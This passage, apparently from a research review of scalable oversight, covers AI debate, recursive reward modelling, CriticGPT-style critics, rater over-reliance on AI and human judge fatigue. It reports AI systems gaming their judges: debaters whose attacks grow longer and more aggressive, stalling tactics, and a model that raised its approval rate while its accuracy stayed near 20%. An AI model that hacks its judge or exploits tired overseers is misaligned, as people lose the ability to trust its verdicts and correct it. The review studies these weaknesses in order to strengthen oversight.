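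Two other experiments, neither involving debate, show that a judge can approve many wrong answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on its own verdicts raised its pass rate on school maths problems from 72% to 94%, while its actual accuracy stayed at about 20%. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that one model left unfinished, as a person who didn't read to the end might.

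In Kenton and colleagues' early debate trials, which had no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every time. They think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrain the debaters. They limited critics to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented the problem but sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, the critic was already becoming more aggressive.

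The word limit may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Kenton and colleagues' critic also had the last word and gained from every rejection, so those rules alone can't ruin a judge's performance. Wells and colleagues allowed much longer criticisms, but also used easier problems and different models.

More rounds seem to protect AI judges. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting the solver reply to the critic made up for most of the loss, even though the replies became accusatory. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) simulated training by generating several arguments and keeping the best. They too found that extra rounds reduced judge hacking where it occurred. But each extra round gives a human judge more to read, and none of these experiments can show when fatigue would begin to outweigh the protection.

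### What an honest opponent needs from the judge

The main reason for optimism is that the other debater can object. A debater can quote the question a stalling opponent hasn't answered, or point out that an opponent's abuse contains no argument. Supporters of debate hope that such objections will make up for what a judge misses through lack of "expertise, care, or time", as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* puts it. Khan and colleagues found some support for this. When they made AI debaters more persuasive, judges' verdicts became more accurate.

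An objection to stalling works only if the judge is still reading when it arrives. She also has to check it, because a dishonest debater can make the same accusation against an honest one. If the stalling is proven, she must count it against the debater responsible rather than get fed up with both. Answering a long argument makes the debate longer, so each objection uses up some of the attention the judge needs to evaluate it.

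AI judges don't always check a critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, adding a critic made the judge accept wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. It made no difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge in those pairs also checked far less once the critic had spoken, treating the criticism as testimony instead of a claim to verify. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, the experiment can't show which mattered more. If people react similarly, a tired judge might leave the checking to the critic.

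Even a truthful critic may struggle to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to recognise wrong solutions, and it learned to do so fairly well. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to sway.

It also matters when the judge rules on a complaint about stalling. In the invented ten-round debate, if an honest debater complains in round three, the judge is wrong 1.1% of the time at that point. If she ignores the complaint until round ten, she will decide it in the same exhausted state that made stalling worthwhile.

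## Does sharing the judging with AI help, as in recursive reward modelling?

Debate rewards each AI system for winning the judge's vote, whereas recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants to help the judge. This help might reduce the time and patience each verdict takes, but a judge with a capable assistant may stop checking.

### Where a person still judges

Leike and colleagues describe the method as a series of systems, $A_1$, $A_2$ and so on. One of their examples is a system that does experiments and writes research papers. Training it might go like this:

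1. $A_1$ reviews papers, reporting whether the experiments are sound and whether the text matches the results. A person judges these reviews, a reward model learns from the judgements, and $A_1$ trains against that reward model.
2. $A_2$ runs experiments and writes papers. The person reads $A_1$'s review of each paper and judges the paper with its help. Those verdicts train a second reward model, which trains $A_2$.
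3. If $A_2$'s papers help people judge something broader, such as a plan for a whole field of research, $A_2$ becomes the assistant for training $A_3$.

A person judges at every level, first the assistant's reports and later the work those reports describe. The person must also approve how the evaluation is split up, though one assistant could propose a split and another could point out what it leaves out. Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which each manager assesses only their own staff, with the user taking part at every level.

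Withdrawal becomes hard to recognise in recursive reward modelling because the user hands over more of the work at each level. A rater who secretly passes her work to a chatbot has withdrawn, but in this scheme the user is meant to pass work to an AI. She needs good grounds for trusting the assistant, and a record of her verdicts won't show whether she has them.

### Judging a book by its parts

OpenAI ran an early trial of this idea. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Software cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised batches of about a dozen summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. At various levels of this process, raters compared pairs of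 summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it was made from, which at the higher levels was a set of summaries.

This saved a lot of effort. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much if people had read whole books.

It also let mistakes through. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A rater who saw only the same passage might well have accepted this, and a rater one level up would have seen only the summary, so both could have missed the mistake without being tired or careless.

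For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full and rated the summaries. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, but its average score was far below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries of any of the parts. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level, the possibility Leike and colleagues had left open. Some of the gap may instead arise because people who have read the whole book can see what a summary has missed.

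### How inattention could build up

A toy model shows what happens if people check less. Suppose each level adds errors to 5% of its results and catches a share $c$ of the errors from the level below. The error rate at level $k$ is then

$$e_k = 0.05 + (1-c)\,e_{k-1},$$

which settles at $0.05/c$ after many levels. If $c$ is 0.8, the long-run error rate is 6.25%. If inattention halves $c$ to 0.4, the rate doubles to 12.5%.

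Halving $c$ does less harm in a short chain. After three levels, it raises the error rate from 6.2% to 9.8%. But inattentive people would probably also let in more new errors. If these doubled to 10% while $c$ halved, the long-run rate would be 25%, four times the original. The book project is an example of $c$ being close to zero, because its raters had no way to check the level below. In the model, errors would then grow by five percentage points at every level and never settle.

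Real errors vary in kind, and a system in training would tend to make more of the kinds nobody caught, so $c$ would fall. Leike and colleagues suggest ways to raise it, such as using several assistants at once or training some of them to look for mistakes. They argue that if the errors stay bounded, one could use the alignment of each system in the chain to show that the next is aligned.

### Critics that look for bugs

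*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant of this kind, built at OpenAI, and calls it only the first step of recursive reward modelling. The assistant, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that quoted lines from an answer and explained what was wrong with them. To train it, contractors hid bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and then ranked several critiques of that code. Because they had planted the bugs themselves, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them, which made judging the assistant much less work than reviewing unfamiliar code.

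The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing each answer. They still missed many more of the planted bugs than CriticGPT did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because people wrote fewer comments when they had no help. Gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs mattered too, but less.

In another test, contractors started from a review written by CriticGPT. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing false or petty complaints, and they added comments of their own less often. The existing review may have discouraged them from looking for more bugs, or CriticGPT may have left few to find. Even after the deletions, their reviews contained more false complaints than those of people working alone.

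CriticGPT also examined answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases lowered the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second rater was about as harsh on only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some people may also have accepted a false critique. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could remove some human biases and introduce new ones.

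### Showing the evidence or the verdict

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI assistant. Trusting an AI more than it deserves is called over-reliance.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which kinds of help have this effect. People recruited on Prolific checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's chatbot and decided whether each was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine got 87.7% of the sentences right, against 75.1% for individual raters. But the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its repeated attempts agreed least. The researchers tried nine forms of AI help on these hard sentences, with about 70 raters for each:

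| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.) Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The reasoning and verdict helped even more when the AI was right, but led many raters to accept mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

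If raters always responded this way, adding the reasoning and verdict would help only when the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. An assistant that good may raise average accuracy, but it makes raters least useful when it is wrong, which is when they are most needed.

The best form of help also changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Greater care may explain some of the raters' improvement, because they averaged 13 ratings an hour, down from 25, but the slower figure includes people who also had the AI's material to read.

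### An assistant that is usually right

Even people who work hard to check an AI assistant's answers can trust it too much. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told 106 freelancers that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Over several weeks, the freelancers worked through 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they chose between two answers, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They recorded how sure they were at each stage.

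GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the freelancers ended up right on 74%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer unread. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer, and that half was right 73% of the time. Experts who looked at the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

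Researching the questions online made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Finding nothing does justify some extra confidence. Suppose a search exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer and finds nothing against it should become 81% sure. But when a search does expose a wrong answer, her confidence in it should drop to zero, so her average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 57%. The freelancers' average rose instead. They may have given too much weight to anything that agreed with GPT-4, as Recchia and colleagues believe. With only 12 wrong answers in the study, it's also possible that the online sources for those questions were unusually misleading.

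Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could chat with an AI model outperformed both the model alone and unaided people. On the general-knowledge questions, people sent the model fewer messages when they got the answer right, and did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest.

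This strategy can look like good oversight. If a person knows half the answers and the AI is right 70% of the time, copying the AI on the other half gives 85% accuracy without any checking. That beats the AI alone, but the person catches none of the AI's mistakes on the unfamiliar half. The message counts are only weak evidence that people did this, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

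### Does help save effort or replace checking?

Quotations from an AI save a rater the trouble of searching. If the AI also gives a verdict, she can avoid the effort of deciding by accepting it. If people over-rely on AI to save effort, paying them for accuracy should make them check more.

Jain and colleagues tested this by doubling the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. The bonus did seem to help unaided raters somewhat on those sentences, where their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely statistically significant difference.

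So laziness probably doesn't fully explain the over-reliance in this experiment. The raters may have believed the explanations, as the freelancers believed GPT-4. But an 80% target may also have seemed unattainable on such hard material, and Jain and colleagues cite an earlier study in which larger rewards reduced over-reliance.

Help can also take more effort to use than it saves. In one version of the experiment, raters saw two full AI arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. Together, these were twice as long as any other form of help. They didn't mislead raters, but they didn't improve accuracy either, even when the AI's own verdict was right. Jain and colleagues think raters may have given up on reading them. CriticGPT's short comments on quoted lines of code required much less effort from the contractors.

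### Leaving the easy cases to AI

Letting the AI judge some cases alone can also save effort. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict whenever it was fairly confident and sent only the 280 hard sentences to people, taking a majority vote of several raters. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the raters also had quotations, although some of that gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

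This cut the number of sentences that needed human attention by 85%. But the published figures imply that about 168 errors remained even in the best version, about 125 of them in sentences no person had looked at. More careful raters could not have caught those. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

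### AI judges instead of people

A developer could replace the human judges altogether. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI judges on claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of the 68 people held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy.

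The researchers then had AI models judge the same claims. Some were copies of GPT-4o with a persona, meaning instructions to judge like someone with a participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
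| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Human tiredness probably doesn't explain the gap between 70.1% and 78.5%. The people judged an average of 8.8 debates each, at about 11 minutes a debate, so they had time to get bored. But the AI judges without personas, which couldn't get tired, did no better than the people. Only the AI judges with personas did better, and it's unclear why the personas helped. In consultancy, personas raised GPT-4o's agreement with the people it was imitating from 52.2% of verdicts to 64.7%. After debates, however, it agreed with them on 66.1% of verdicts with a persona and 67.9% without one, so closer imitation doesn't seem to explain the gain.

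Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI. They tested AI judges on claims about COVID-19 and the climate, but compared them with people only on COVID-19. GPT-4o both argued and judged the debates, and its training data may have included some of the relevant research, which would give it an advantage that no human judge had.

### AI judges that don't check

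An AI judge can fail to check an argument for reasons other than fatigue. Elasky and colleagues concluded from their five pairs of models that a critic helps only if it recognises wrong answers better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's claims. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge did its own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. In one of the other pairs, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

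A companion article by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, gives an example of each outcome. In one programming problem, the solution had to build a tree of $n$ connected points whose branch sizes added up to a given total, but it accepted some totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample cases, found nothing wrong and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which gave the judge a small, easy calculation to check instead of a long program. The judge then tried three points with a total of 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the solution.

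In the other example, a program gave the wrong answer when its input was zero, and the critic correctly said so. The judge drew up a table of test cases that looked careful. For an input of zero, the table described a special rule that didn't exist in the program, and the judge dismissed the objection. A person might do something similar by glancing at the code and assuming the programmer had thought of that case.

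Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the pairs where debate helped, leaving out the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts. If people respond the same way, one short critique might be enough, which would spare them much of the reading. But Elasky and colleagues did not train the models to win, and in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, a chance to reply helped protect a weak judge. Results from AI judges also may not apply to people, since Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker AI models.

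An AI judge trained on people's verdicts can also inherit the habits those people share. For example, people might skim the last rounds of a debate when they judge in the evening, then read properly again the next morning. An AI judge trained without the time of each verdict may learn to give late rounds too little weight in every debate.

It isn't known how often AI judges inherit habits from the people whose verdicts they are trained on. A 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, found that strong AI judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time but favoured long answers, answers in certain positions and their own writing. Hurried raters can also favour long answers, but that doesn't show that the AI judges learned the habit from people. Researchers could test this by training one AI judge on verdicts from the start of people's sessions and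 another on verdicts from the end, then giving both the same debates.

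## Which designs keep human verdicts reliable?

An AI judge trained on people's verdicts can copy their bad habits, so developers who automate the judging still need good human verdicts. Researchers have suggested many ways to get them but have tried only a few with people judging AI output, and in those trials they rarely recorded how tired, bored or annoyed the judges were.

### Shorter arguments, shorter sessions and breaks

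Debate researchers mostly guard against fatigue by keeping arguments short. Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three 100-word turns, so even the longest debate took under two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Because everybody had the same limit, the results can't show whether the limit held people's attention. A tight limit also rules out some honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two arguments of around 30 steps each, and a debater with 300 words would have about ten words for each step.

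Short sessions are normal in research on crowdworkers. When *In Crowd Veritas* asked workers about studies that had brought them back repeatedly, 48% of the studies had used 15-minute sessions and 96% had kept sessions to an hour or less. These figures don't show whether short sessions improve the work. Very short sessions may even end before people do some of their best work. In the million image labels that Liao and colleagues analysed, disagreement with the majority fell for about the first hour and a half, then began to rise.

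The evidence on breaks comes from similar work and is mixed. A half-hour break reduced or removed the decline among Mackworth's clock-watchers, but the Swedish nurses judged much the same before and after a break. *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a dataset of 3,000 Bengali memes, used a strict schedule. Its annotators worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with 10 to 15 minutes away from the memes after each. They also aimed to stop at 40 to 50 memes a day. This limit was based on their own reports from a trial phase, not on a measured drop in accuracy. They had said that beyond this number they paid less attention and found fine distinctions harder, especially about sarcasm and offensiveness.

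Breaks like these take up about a fifth of the working day. Suppose a developer settles each comparison by majority vote, and raters are right 75% of the time and err independently. If breaks raised their accuracy to about 77%, that would make up for losing a fifth of the votes. An experiment would need roughly 7,000 verdicts with breaks and 7,000 without to detect such a small gain, so breaks could easily be worthwhile even if no experiment has detected a benefit.

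A change of task might do as much good as a rest, since a telephone call also revived Mackworth's observers. Hata and colleagues cite research on "micro-diversions" in crowdwork and on very short breaks in data entry. Varying the work is still only an idea for oversight, but a rater could, for example, alternate between checking facts and comparing styles. Raters would need time to get back into each task, and a judge who switches halfway through a debate may forget who conceded what.

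Another idea is to send each item to whoever is freshest. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that recommends annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. It led to fewer labelling errors than a system that ignored mood and fatigue. But the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua programmed fatigue to worsen their performance by 2% in some runs and 4% in others. The result shows that such a system can use a fatigue effect if one exists, but it doesn't show that real annotators have one. With real people, the system would also need honest reports of tiredness, which raters paid by the item have a reason not to give.

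### Making judges read on

A third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, requiring at least one more round in both cases, which would give the debaters a chance to answer the judge's latest reason. The extra round would also give judges who were already right more to read, which could tire them for the next debate.

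A judge who has to sit through another round may not read it, either. Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, yet inattention contributed to 25 of their judges' wrong verdicts in debates. Their published error rates imply nearly 60 wrong verdicts in total, so inattention contributed to roughly 40% of them. The share was about the same, 38%, in Michael and colleagues' debates, where judges could stop whenever they liked.

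Michael and colleagues also suggest rewarding judges more for being right. In the closest test in oversight, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus to accurate raters, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy.

### Paying and checking raters when there is no right answer

Preference rating often has no correct answer to reward, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to check a rater's effort anyway. The company can compare her choices with an expert's or check them for consistency. The paper's model assumes that she either reads a pair of answers properly or picks at random.

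The choice of check matters. Suppose a careless rater reads only 70% of pairs, and attentive people prefer the better answer 80% of the time, as in the earlier example. An attentive rater would agree with an expert on 68% of pairs and the careless rater on about 63%. The company would need about 600 expert judgements to tell the two raters apart reliably.

Suppose attentive people repeat their own choices 90% of the time. The careless rater does so only about 70% of the time, because a guess on either occasion can make her two choices differ, and 25 repeated pairs are enough to identify her. The company may need more pairs than that. The ten people in the small memory study described earlier repeated only 68% of their choices, and at that rate the company would need about 200 pairs.

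Showing a rater the same pair twice won't reveal that she always picks the longer answer, because she will make the same choice both times. Detecting this bias requires an expert to check her choices, or a pair in which the longer answer has a planted flaw.

Liu and colleagues then compare two ways to base pay on such checks. A threshold bonus pays a fixed sum to anyone whose score passes a mark, while a proportional bonus rises steadily with the score. In their model, the company incurs a loss because it can't observe effort directly. With $n$ checked items, the loss shrinks like $1/n$ under a proportional bonus, but only like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a threshold bonus. Checking four times as many items cuts the loss to a quarter with a proportional bonus, but only to just under half with a threshold bonus.

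That result comes from a mathematical model of raters who weigh pay against effort, not from an experiment. But Hata and colleagues saw another drawback of thresholds in practice. When workers faced a high threshold and could see their scores, most of them quit after falling below it.

Planted errors might also help people stay alert. In its agenda, UK AISI notes that a person auditing an AI system's actions may see almost nothing wrong for long stretches, which makes it hard to keep paying attention, and asks for remedies. Planting errors makes them more common, though the company pays for verdicts it doesn't need. If errors are still rare, telling people after each item whether they were right could make them more reluctant to report an error, as it did in the laboratory searches.

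A simpler check uses only the labels themselves. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend watching for long runs of the same label, because the average run in their tweet data grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is a weak signal, since an attentive person reading their mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets in random order would average about 1.6. A developer who dismissed people for slightly longer runs would lose some careful raters.

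### Abstaining and filtering

Some judges would rather abstain than guess. When Parrish and colleagues made abstaining pay better, judges gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Discarding low-confidence verdicts has a similar effect. Carro and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Overall, 61.3% of verdicts were correct. Among those given with a confidence of at least 85, 75.0% were correct, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. A developer who kept only these would have about 21 right and 7 wrong out of every 100 verdicts collected, instead of 61 right and 39 wrong. The discarded verdicts probably include those on most of the hard questions, where human verdicts would be most useful for training a reward model.

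Filtering out whole raters can also remove honest dissent. A rater who is the only one to find a joke cruel gets the same agreement score as one who clicked the wrong button. Ghafouri and colleagues' filter avoids this problem by comparing raters with themselves, but as described earlier, it can wrongly flag careful raters as inconsistent. It may be safest to use either filter to select raters whose work should be reviewed, rather than to delete their work automatically.

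### Calmer arguments

To remedy hostility, an AI could rewrite both debaters' arguments in the same plain style before the judge reads them, but this is only a proposal. UK AISI asks in its agenda for tools that paraphrase material for human auditors, but those tools are meant to hide sensitive information.

Removing rudeness would probably do little to change which side wins, since rude openings barely affected how persuasive an argument was in the political experiments. Removing unearned confidence might help more, because Hosking and colleagues' raters missed many errors in assertive answers.

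However, a debater's confidence is sometimes justified, and a neutral rewrite hides it. Suppose a debater states half its claims flatly and hedges the other half, and is right on 95% of the flat claims and 60% of the hedged ones. A judge with time to check half the claims could check only the hedged ones and cover 89% of the errors. After a neutral rewrite she can't tell the two kinds apart, so checking half the claims would cover only 50% of the errors on average. UK AISI's list of open questions includes whether AI systems give reliable signals of this kind. The rewriting system could also change an argument's meaning, and the judge would have no way of noticing.

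Rules of conduct don't alter the debater's words. Researchers have tried them mainly in training with AI judges. For example, Kenton and colleagues' word limits kept a critic's attacks short but didn't fully stop them from becoming more aggressive. Someone would have to enforce a rule against insults, and a debater could learn to express contempt politely.

Strict rules against lying can also lead to wrong verdicts. In the original proposal for debate, the judge was supposed to punish an exposed lie as heavily as possible. Michael and colleagues left this rule out because honest debaters also make mistakes, but their judges usually turned against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. In about two of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the debater defending the right answer had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. A strict rule would have made such losses more likely.

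### Cooperation instead of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the contest between AI advisers. Two advisers start with different answers to a difficult question in a field such as physics or law. On each turn they look for the crux, the specific point their disagreement depends on, and then each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a judge reads the exchange.

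Jiang and colleagues tried this on 620 questions where exactly one adviser was right at the start. On average, judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the same advisers debated. But the judges were weaker AI models, and they had very little to decide. In the cases where the researchers counted, the advisers ended up agreeing 607 times and the judge accepted their answer 605 times. The advisers still disagreed only 12 times. If $q$ is the judge's chance of picking the right side in a remaining disagreement, then

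$$\text{accuracy} \approx P(\text{advisers agree on the right answer}) + P(\text{they still disagree}) \times q,$$

and here the second probability was about 2%. A tired judge would do almost as well as a rested one, but only because neither would be supervising much.

The comparison also makes cooperation look somewhat better than it is, because debate made these judges less accurate than when they read each adviser's case separately, which left them right 57.0% of the time. The more accurate adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time before any discussion, so someone who knew which one to trust would have done better by accepting its answer without reading its case. With a stronger judge, debate did slightly better than cooperation.

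Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are competent and trying to find the truth. Debate's supporters want a method that works when that assumption fails, which is the main disagreement between the two approaches. If both advisers settle on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge gets no warning. They argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat debate as well. They didn't measure hostility, so it is only a reasonable guess that cooperating advisers would irritate a human judge less.

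### One short debate per person

Carro and colleagues used several of these safeguards with human judges. They recruited about 690 people on Prolific and kept 507, each of whom made one decision. They dropped people who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and a few others at random to balance the groups.

People first chose between two statements on a scientific topic and said how sure they were. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion laboratory, had produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it had failed to sustain any fusion. After a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or a session with one copy as a consultant, most people answered the same question again. One group answered a related question instead, to test whether they had learned something more general.

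| Method | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, same question afterwards | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, related question afterwards | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate on the same question and from the two kinds of vote were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each, after correction for the number of tests). Among the 92 people who answered the same question again, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four did the reverse. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale but did not make them more accurate. People given consultancy also earned less per hour than those who read debates (£11.48 against £16.93), so they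 may have tried less hard.

The researchers formed the three-person panels after the judging, by grouping people who had read the same debate. Most of the improvement in the votes came from the debates, since individual judges in a largely overlapping sample were already right 61.3% of the time. Compared with that figure, a majority vote added about one percentage point. Weighting by confidence added about three more, or two extra correct groups out of 72. If three people were each right 61.3% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 67% of the time. The actual votes fell short of that, perhaps because people made the same mistakes on the same debates, though with 72 groups the gap could also be chance.

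Discussion didn't improve accuracy for the participants who talked in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Results from panels of AI judges suggest that conformity is one reason. When three copies of the same model discussed a debate, a judge in the minority was about three times as likely to change its answer as one in the majority. When the panel had to agree, its accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. If people conform in the same way, it would be safer to collect their votes before they talk.

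The study did not measure fatigue. Each person read a single short debate, so the design avoids long sessions and doesn't show how to keep judges reliable during them. The debate training runs by Wells and colleagues used about 51,000 debates each, so limiting each person to one verdict would require about 51,000 judges per run, or about 154,000 with three votes on every debate. The judges would also get no practice at judging.

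### Juries that get tired together

Voudouris proposes debate-by-jury, in which several people judge the same debate. He argues that juries help when jurors' errors are fairly independent, but can amplify a shared bias. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) also suggests looking for the right number and type of judges.

Tiredness can turn independent errors into shared ones. Suppose a jury decides by majority and each juror is tired half the time. Each juror is wrong 20% of the time when rested and 60% when tired, or 40% overall.

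| Jurors | Error if they tire independently | Error if they all tire together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 7 | 29% | 37% |
| 21 | 17% | 41% |

Seven jurors who tire together are wrong 3% of the time when rested but 71% when tired, which is worse than one tired juror. Adding more people makes the tired verdicts even less accurate, and a jury of 21 does slightly worse overall than a single person. Staggering the sessions therefore matters, because it keeps the jurors on any one debate from all being at the end of a shift. A schedule that always had three or four of the seven rested would bring the error rate down to about 27%.

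These figures depend on tired jurors being wrong more than half the time. Guessing between two answers would make them wrong only half the time, so a higher error rate requires a shared shortcut, such as siding with the longer argument when it is wrong. If tired jurors only guessed, a jury of seven who tired together would be wrong 27% of the time, still better than a single juror (35%).

Rest would help more than staggering. One rested juror is wrong 20% of the time, less often than the staggered jury of seven, and costs a seventh as much. A developer with a fixed budget might do better to buy fewer verdicts, all from jurors who have just had a break.

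Staggering also makes the data look worse, because it lowers agreement between jurors. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having everyone label each batch within the same short period, because their students agreed most on tweets they had labelled within a minute of one another. In the worked example, two jurors agree 60% of the time if they tire together and 52% if they tire independently. A manager who chose the schedule with the higher agreement would choose the one that makes the jury wrong more often.

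AI judges don't get tired, but they can still make the same mistakes as each other. *SLMJury* (2026) took its five best AI judges and tested how accurately every possible panel of three judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, and used three times the computation.

Ideally, the developer would count only the rested jurors' votes. If the seven jurors tired independently, this would cut the jury's error rate from 29% to about 12%. Weighting votes by confidence could achieve part of that reduction if tired people felt less sure, but nobody in Carro and colleagues' study judged for long enough to show whether tired people do feel less sure.

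*Can we trust the judge* proposes a more direct measurement. The judge would respond to each smaller claim within a debate, so researchers could estimate how well she separates true claims from false ones and whether her confidence matches her accuracy. If she was doing badly by the last few claims, they could discount her verdict or send her for a break. But responding to every claim is more work than giving one verdict at the end, so the measurement could itself tire her.
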